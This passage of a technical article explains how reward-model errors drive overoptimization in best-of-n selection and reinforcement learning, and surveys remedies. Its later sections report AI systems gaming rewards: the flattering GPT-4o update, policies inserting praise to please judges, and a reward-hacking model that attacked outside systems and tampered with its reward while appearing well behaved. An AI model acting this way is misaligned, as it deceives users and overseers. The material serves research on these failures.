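| 100 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

The glitchy model ranks 99% of random pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the noisy one, and it also chooses better among 16 candidates. But a batch of 1,000 candidates almost always contains some glitches, and the candidate with the largest glitch is chosen regardless of its quality.

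Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out how the distribution of scoring errors affects the true quality of the highest-scoring candidate, assuming that quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it. With normal errors, the candidate's expected quality approaches the maximum as the number of candidates grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off somewhere above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve, it eventually returns to the average of a random candidate.

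If worse candidates have larger errors in their scores, choosing the highest score can give a worse result than choosing at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. The worst candidates then have the best chance of an extremely high score. In one simulation of this kind, the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the true quality of the chosen candidate eventually fell as the number of candidates grew.

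Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in real reward models, using public data with 32 responses per prompt on five kinds of task. In 6 of 65 combinations of reward model and task, the responses in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. All six involved writing programs. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, chose a correct program most often when it had two to choose from, and 5.9 percentage points less often when it had 32. Three others did 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than random choice. Failures were uncommon, but the data can't show what would happen with hundreds of candidates.

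### How far selection moves a policy

To compare amounts of optimization, researchers measure how far the system's outputs have moved from those of the original policy. The usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If the original policy gives output $y$ the probability $Q(y)$ and the new one gives it $P(y)$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence would be 0 if the billing agent changed nothing. It starts on patch B a quarter of the time, so always starting on B would give a divergence of $\log(1/0.25) \approx 1.39$.

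Best-of-n also changes what the system submits, even though the policy's weights stay the same. Suppose $u$ is a response's position in the ranking of everything the policy might write, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A single attempt is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. For the best of $n$ attempts to fall at $u$, one of the $n$ must land there and the other $n-1$ must land below it, so its probability density is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the winner,

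$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$, this is about 1.84. For 1,000 candidates it is only 5.91, so each further increase requires many more attempts.

### Where true quality peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment on how true quality changes as optimization increases. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and measured the results with the gold model.

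The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in average gold score over the original policy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The number $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

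The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near $d = 0$, because its slope there is infinite.

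One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 candidates, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a lower gold score. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it slightly above the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far either departs from what people want.

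If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, they would slow the rise in quality but could not reverse it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length after it stopped helping.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could be optimized further against them and reached a higher gold score. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size had less effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

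Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence, to keep the policy close to the original. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. It affected the gold score the way stopping training early would. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same overoptimization.

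### How much search can the labels support?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more comparisons helped but did not find a clear formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

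$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

They derive this from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of all the responses suits any given prompt. In this model, they prove that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\; \log(1+2pM)\big)}$$

$K$ limits the gain even for a system that knows every true reward. The best of $n$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, and choosing it requires a KL divergence $K$ of roughly $\log n$. The gain therefore grows only with the square root of $K$.

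The limit from $M$ arises because the labels cover only some responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the current prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the labels contain no information about any other response. The system therefore can do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$, however many new candidates it generates, and the expected value of that best response grows only as the square root of $\log(2pM)$. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons allows a gain within a constant factor of the limit.

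To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When they added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the square root still explained about 95% to 96%.

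There is strong evidence that more data helps only slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2% for the smallest proxy), and slightly better for that proxy when the labels were noisy. Curves based on $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The simplified model also ignores the way reward models constantly apply what they learned from one response to similar ones. The law still fits new prompts closely, which is encouraging, but the derivation can't fully explain why.

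If a system searches harder without new data, the law implies that its gains stop once $K$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$. Beyond that point, its results stay level at best, and with an ordinary reward model they may get worse, as they did in the 2022 experiment. Even with new data, progress is slow. Ignoring constants, a 10% larger gain requires $\log M$ to grow by 21%, for example from 10,000 comparisons to about 69,000. $K$ also has to grow by 21%, which requires about seven times as many candidates.

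### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of candidates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why the right limit is hard to find. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, they prove that best-of-n falls short of a given better policy by at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The number $C$ is larger when the original policy seldom produces the good responses that the better policy produces more often. The term $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the original policy's responses. As the batch grows, the first term shrinks because the batch is more likely to contain a good response, while the second grows because the batch is also more likely to contain a rare response that the reward model badly overrates.

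Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so the mean squared error is 0.0025. A single bad response could account for all of this error if the policy writes it 1% of the time and the reward model overrates it by 0.5 ($0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0025$). A batch of 100 candidates contains that response 63% of the time, compared with 1% for a single attempt. The best number of candidates depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a system usually doesn't know, especially for a particular prompt.

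Gui and colleagues instead used half of their examples with known outcomes to set the limit and the other half to test it. In the six programming cases where the highest scores were misleading, the limit raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points over always choosing from 32 candidates. Across all 65 cases, the average gain was only 0.9 points. They could not tell from the shape of the scores alone which cases needed a limit, so a system without any known outcomes could not use this method.

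### Choosing more cautiously

Instead of reducing the number of candidates, a system can put less trust in the single highest score. Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic rule that chooses at random among candidates above a threshold $\lambda$, with probabilities proportional to how far each score exceeds it. The system sets the threshold so that the average excess, counting candidates below it as zero, equals a chosen number $\beta$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the curves above.)

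Suppose one of 100 candidates scores 1.0, 19 score 0.8 and 80 score 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.31, because $(1 \times 0.69 + 19 \times 0.49)/100 = 0.1$. The rule picks the top candidate only about 7% of the time and one of the 19 that score 0.8 about 93% of the time, while best-of-n would always pick the top one. This avoids most of the harm if the top candidate is an overrated failure, but it also means the rule usually misses the top candidate when it is the only excellent one.

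Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right $\beta$, this rule achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee, up to a constant factor. For any fixed $\beta$, the guarantee still holds as the number of candidates grows. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n became less accurate with too many candidates, while the pessimistic rule did not. But the best $\beta$ depends on the reward model's error, so the system needs some estimate of its own reliability.

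An ensemble, or group of reward models, can estimate that reliability from how much its members disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model on the same data, each with a different random starting point and order of examples. They then combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

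Suppose the five models give patch B scores of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, while one model gives patch A a score of 5.0 and the other four each give it 0.25. Patch A has the higher average, 1.2 to 1.0, because of one faulty score. Patch B ranks higher if the patches are compared by their lowest score (0.8 to 0.25) or by their average minus half the variance (0.99 to −0.61).

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with open models, and made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. They found that best-of-n overoptimized with a single reward model. They saw no overoptimization with up to 12,500 candidates when they used the lowest score from several reward models or penalized disagreement among them, and final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than with a single model. Averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimization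 when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. Most of the ensembles' benefit came from the first four or five models.

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members disagree. Taking the lowest score helps if at least one model doesn't overrate the response, but models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. For instance, the three coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested usually agreed in their forecasts, and when they agreed, they were usually wrong.

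A KL penalty can also be too weak when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves. Suppose the original policy writes a worthless response once in a million attempts, and the reward model gives that response a score of 1,000. A new policy that writes it 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.08, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. The penalty therefore hardly discourages the change, even though the policy's true quality hasn't improved.

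Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this problem in the two reward models they tested. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. When they searched for text with unusually high scores, the best example was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and hardly raised the average score. But scores can look normal even when their errors aren't, and the reward models were small by current standards.

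These methods make better use of a fixed reward model, but none adds new information about which responses are good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated what might happen if developers collected new labels and retrained the reward model during reinforcement learning. If $k$ equal rounds cover the same total distance $d$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, the final gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than it would be without retraining. Retraining would then reduce the losses from responses unlike the training data, but not the part of the optimizer's curse that comes from ordinary random error, because $\alpha$ already includes that part.

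## How do errors in the scores get into training?

When scores serve as training rewards, a wrong score changes the billing agent's policy and so affects every later attempt. If the agent only uses scores to choose among finished patches, a wrong score can affect only that choice.

### One wrong score, update by update

Suppose developers train the agent on its choice of opening edit. As before, patches A, B and C succeed 40%, 80% and 20% of the time, and the policy initially chooses them 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. The reward model scores B and C correctly but gives A 0.9 instead of 0.4, perhaps because A's code looks tidy. Training subtracts the average score over the agent's attempts, initially 0.70, from each patch's score. This gives A an advantage of +0.20, B +0.10 and C −0.50.

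A simple update multiplies each option's probability by $e^{\text{advantage}}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

| Updates | Starts on A | Starts on B | Starts on C | Average score | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 59% | 27% | 15% | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 70% | 26% | 4% | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.46 |
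| 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The true chance of success rises as the agent learns to avoid the worst patch, then falls as it chooses A more often and B less often. The overoptimization curves have a similar shape. With correct scores, ten updates would have raised the true chance of success to 0.78.

The error also affects B, which has the right score. By the third update, A has pulled the average above 0.8, so B counts as worse than average and training makes it less likely. The agent tries A more and more often, so a growing share of its training data carries the wrong score.

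### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually right. A systematic error depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error, for example by writing the keyword, but not a random one.

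Suppose a checker accepts broken patches with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects working ones with probability $\rho^-$, at random. A working patch then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a broken one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect checker. If the checker accepts 20% of broken patches and rejects 30% of working ones, $J$ is 0.5, so the rewards still favour working patches but only half as strongly. At $J = 0$ the rewards contain no information about whether a patch works, and below 0 they favour broken patches.

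In most experiments, random errors slow learning without changing its direction. When the amount of training is fixed, slower learning means lower final accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% accuracy on competition mathematics when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4, so the formula is incomplete.

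Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always find the right answer, and deliberately added errors to the checker. With a correct checker, accuracy reached 85.6%.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Rose more slowly, usually to about the same level |
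| Rejects right answers in one common format | Rose more slowly, while the model dropped the format |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levelled off at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Fell to 0.6% |

The two keywords had different effects because the model learned to write different text around each one. It put "Certainly" at the start of an answer and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. To include "python", it wrote a short program and then made up the program's output.

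The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. A keyword that the model rarely used at first caused few errors, but training rewarded each one, so the model used the keyword more. The damage depended on how often the model already used the keyword and how much extra reward this earned. When the keyword worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

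Reward models trained on human choices can learn the raters' consistent biases. Suppose two replies are equally good, but tired raters pick the more flattering one 60% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in favour of flattery, and more labels from the same raters only make its estimate of that gap more precise. If the raters' mistakes were random, they would pick each reply about half the time and the gap would be close to zero. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models probably learn consistent biases in this way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence.

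Such biases can account for much of an apparent improvement. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained on a step-level reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased.

Systematic errors can do less harm than random ones. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a small vision-language model to compare clips of a cart balancing a pole. About 46% of its labels were wrong, yet an agent learned the task from them. With the same share of random errors, the agent failed completely. Despite the vision-language model's mistakes, the learned reward still favoured the right behaviour in most situations.

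A model can improve during training even when its rewards are uninformative. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints (saved versions) of the language model OLMo-2 on the same attempts with random rewards. With one set of attempts, the checkpoints had average gains of 13.7 and 2.9 percentage points, respectively. To attribute a gain to its reward model, a study therefore needs a comparison run with random rewards.

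### How noise turns into optimism

A critic can introduce errors even when the final rewards are correct, because it learns partly from its own later estimates. The effect is easiest to see in Q-learning, an older method in which a system learns $Q$ for every action and prefers the action with the highest estimate. Its training target for an action is the immediate reward $r$ plus the highest estimate in the next state, multiplied by a discount $\gamma$:

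$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose the next state offers four actions, each truly worth 0.5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero, but the highest of four such estimates is on average 1.03 standard deviations too high. Without discounting or an immediate reward, the target therefore averages about 0.60.

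This is the optimizer's curse again, but now the system learns the inflated estimate. If the preceding state also offers four equally good actions, the system learns that each is worth about 0.60, and the highest of the four estimates averages 0.71. Five steps back, the target exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability of success.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified the problem. They proved that with $n$ equally good actions, and errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the overestimate before discounting is

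$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

A standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to $\varepsilon \approx 0.17$, so four actions again give an overestimate of about 0.10. The overestimate is smaller when one action is clearly better than the rest, which Thrun and Schwartz expected to be common in games. When they trained a simulated robot to reach a goal, one kind of network often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

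*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed keeping two sets of estimates, each learned from different experiences. One set chooses the action and the other supplies its value. In the example with four equal actions, the first set still overestimates the chosen action, but the second set's error for that action is independent and averages zero, so the target averages 0.50.

The method can set the target too low when actions differ in value. If one action is worth 0.5 and another 0.4, with the same errors as before, the first set picks the worse action 24% of the time. The target then averages 0.48, while ordinary Q-learning's averages 0.52.

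Van Hasselt tested both methods on roulette, where an average one-dollar bet loses about five cents. With one common learning schedule, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than \$22 after 100,000 rounds of updates. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner.

### Critics that can't tell which step is better

The critic in PPO takes no maximum, so this source of optimism doesn't apply directly, but the critic can still credit the wrong steps.

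In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how well the critic ranks reasoning steps when PPO trains language models on mathematics. They estimated the true value of each step by letting the policy finish the problem 256 times from that point. They then checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best of five possible next steps from the same state. For most of training, the critic did little better than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time.

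This critic was well trained by the usual measure, since its values explained 70% to 90% of the variation in outcomes. But as with forecasts of whole tasks, a critic can reach a high figure just by recognising which problems are hard. Most steps also barely changed the chance of success, so the critic had to detect small differences. Its errors were larger later in a solution, and Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised common openings and could not handle the more varied steps that followed.

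VinePPO replaces the critic with sampled continuations. It samples nine from each step of a solution and calculates the step's advantage as the change in the share of correct answers from before the step to after it. These estimates are noisy, but their errors are random and tend to cancel out over many updates, whereas a critic can repeat the same mistake every time.

The new method, VinePPO, reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both models and on both sets of problems. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and twice as long for one with 7 billion. But the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time and the larger one in two-thirds, because they needed far fewer rounds.

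VinePPO requires a way to restart from any step and a reliable check of every final answer. The billing agent could restart from any edit, but without tests it would have to score the continuations with a reward model. The reward model's systematic errors would remain in those scores. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey, adds that restarting from the text alone may not exactly restore the model's original state.

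### When the policy outgrows its reward model

A reward model can also become less accurate while its weights stay the same, because training moves the policy toward outputs unlike those people labelled. If the reward model learned from a beginner's patches, its scores may not be useful for an expert's patches, or for patches from a policy trained to score highly on it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the modern method, already dealt with this problem by running three processes at once. The policy acted and learned from the reward model's scores, people compared pairs of short clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. With 700 comparisons per task, the policy did nearly as well in simulated robotics as one trained on the true reward. A one-legged simulated robot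 learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons gathered in under an hour.

The researchers then collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it. In Pong, a video game like table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies. The early clips probably showed the agent mostly missing the ball, so the reward model could learn that returning it was good but had little evidence about how to win a point. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback during training.

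Choosing which clips to label is harder. The researchers usually picked pairs on which several reward models disagreed, but in some tasks this worked worse than picking at random.

Recent evidence confirms that a fixed evaluator becomes less accurate as the model it scores changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, and a step-level reward model that lost accuracy during reinforcement learning. Most published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs, so they may understate the errors that occur during training. These findings support refreshing the labels, but they don't establish how often developers need to do this or how much it would help.

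### The flattering GPT-4o update

New feedback helps only if it measures the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published by OpenAI, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

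A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training changes. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of each change.

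Adding a new signal to the reward can reverse the policy's incentives even if the scores from each signal stay the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

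Before release, the update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. But users' approval was also part of the reward, so a test based on approval would probably share the reward's bias toward flattery. OpenAI had no release test specifically for flattery. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour in a model as a reason to block its release.

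### Policies that learn to please a judge

When a language model judges a policy's work, the policy can raise its reward by adding favourable comments about that work. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports this from the training of a world model for terminals, web pages and other environments. A judge scored the predictions on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. The policy began inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without improving its predictions.

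The team used three countermeasures. A tenth of the reward came from a program that checks some predictions exactly and that praise can't influence. The judge had to require an exact match for any content that the environment fully determines, so praise there would earn nothing. The system passed only the predicted output to the judge, without the policy's reasoning.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, measured how far a judge's scores can depart from real quality. They trained a small language model to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. The judge compared each prediction with the person's real reply and scored how well it matched in meaning and information. The scores rose throughout training, but the model assigned the real replies lower probability. Their average log-probability, where higher is better, fell from −3.56 to −4.4,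 or to −10.2 when the model reasoned before answering.

In a blind test on 100 conversations, human evaluators preferred the original model's reply to the real one 36.5% of the time. They never preferred the reply of a model trained on the judge's scores to the real reply, because that model's replies were wordy and full of needless affirmations. Training directly on the real replies instead raised the rate to 47.25%, and to 49.75% when the model also learned to reason before replying.

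Some policies stop attempting the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct solution. In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### When cheating spreads

These policies learned to exploit particular errors in their rewards, which is called reward hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking learned in training can lead to other kinds of misconduct.

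Anthropic researchers later examined this on a larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model in 80 environments that they knew were open to cheating, and the model learned to cheat there. In separate simulated security tests, it attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, whereas the version from before this training never carried out unauthorised attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward.

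The researchers think the experiment plausibly resembles training in which developers make no serious effort to prevent cheating, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces this result. The model appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader and misconduct offered no obvious reward, so ordinary behavioural tests could miss the problem.

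## What happens when a model is trained on its own verdicts?

The billing agent has no tests, and its developers may not have labelled patches for training a reward model. They could instead have the agent's own model judge each patch it writes, then train the model on the patches it approves. This process requires no human feedback, so it could continue as long as the developers have computing power.

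Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that training a model on its own verdicts can't create information the model doesn't already have. It can help only if the model uses some knowledge when it judges that it doesn't use when it acts, and so judges better than it acts.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage. Let $J(f)$ be the average true quality of what model $f$ writes, and $J(f_w)$ the average after the model filters or reweights its outputs by its own scores. The generation-verification gap is

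$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

Suppose 45% of the agent's patches for a bug work, and the agent approves 80% of the working patches and 30% of the broken ones. Among the approved patches, the share that work is

$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.8}{0.45 \times 0.8 + 0.55 \times 0.3} \approx 0.69$$

so the gap is 24 percentage points. If the agent approved the same share of working and broken patches, the gap would be zero. If it approved more of the broken ones, the gap would be negative and training would make the agent worse. The filter works within each task, so a judge that can only distinguish hard tasks from easy ones has a gap of zero too.

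Checking a sudoku is easier than solving it, because a checker only has to confirm that no number repeats. Song and colleagues gave language models 4-by-4 puzzles. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised this to 25.8%. But filtering barely changed the accuracy of the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Checking a puzzle still takes some reasoning, and these models apparently couldn't do it reliably.

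There was almost no gap on trivia questions at any model size. A model that never learned who wrote a book can't work it out by looking at its own guess. Qwen2-72B, for example, answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering changed this by less than one percentage point.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) later found, in *The Future of Facts*, that checking can be easier than answering for facts too. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real facts that were reported moderately often. The two studies' results may differ because Song and colleagues' models had to reject wrong answers they had just produced themselves, which is probably harder than rejecting the ones Davidson and colleagues supplied.

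Davidson and colleagues also found that models trained on an updated answer to a question gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A model that trained on its own verdicts could therefore reward itself for outdated answers.

The gap tends to close as training proceeds. Song and colleagues trained four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on answers to grade-school math problems that the models had generated and approved themselves. The gap fell almost to zero in all four within two or three rounds. Single answers became more accurate, but the chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts fell. The researchers suspect that the models rejected right answers that they rarely gave, and so converged on wrong answers to some questions.

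### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues call this kind of training sharpening, because it concentrates the policy's probability on the responses that the model itself rates highest. If $r_{\text{self}}$ is the model's own score, a sharpened policy approximately chooses

$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_y\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

The score can be a judge's verdict, but their theory uses a simpler one, the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole response. A model may need training to produce its own most probable response because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it starts a reply with "Skip" 60% of the time and then has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each complete reply has a probability of 6%. It starts with "Insert" the other 40% of the time and then continues in the same way 90% of the time, so that reply has a probability of 36%. Picking the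 most likely word at each step leads to one of the 6% replies. Finding the most probable reply can be extremely hard, even though calculating the probability of any given reply is easy.

In one study, researchers had seven models write 50 responses to each question in six sets of tasks and keep the most probable one. This often gave more accurate answers than picking the most likely word at each step. In a smaller set of experiments, training models on the responses they had selected this way also improved their accuracy.

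Sharpening works only when the responses a model is most confident in are also the best ones. If training uses the log-probability as the score, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi(y)\, e^{\log \pi(y)/\beta} = \pi(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each probability is squared and then rescaled. The billing agent initially chooses patches A, B and C 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, so one round of training would raise A to 67%. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies training in which the updated model recalculates the score every round. Two more rounds of this kind would raise A to 89% and then 99%. Since A works only 40% of the time, the agent's chance of success would fall from 45% to 40% as it became more certain.

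### Do models favour their own work?

Models often judge their own work leniently. When Song and colleagues had models rate their own mathematics answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response. The model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

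A model can be lenient towards its own work without favouring it over equally good work by others. Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own, and in the small coding test described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro gave higher forecasts to GPT's patches than to its own.

For self-training, whether a model can tell its good attempts from its bad ones matters more than whether its scores are too high or too low overall. Taking two points off every score would not change which attempts it prefers. But if most attempts get a 10, the scores are little help in choosing which to keep. When judging an attempt, a model may also repeat the mistake it made in producing it.

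### Self-training with outside help

The best-known early method comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of how to judge replies. The model had written the judgments itself, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

In each further round, the model wrote four replies to each new request and scored them out of five. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each request and trained the model on these pairs with DPO (direct preference optimization), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely without a separate reward model.

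| | After training on human data | After one round of self-training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of a reply | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model got better at both replying and judging, so each round began with a slightly better judge. But most of the improvement in judging came from human data. Before the model trained on the examples of judgments, it agreed with human rankings only 65.1% of the time. The replies also more than doubled in length, which may have helped them win, since judges often favour longer text. The researchers compared some replies themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and also preferred the later versions.

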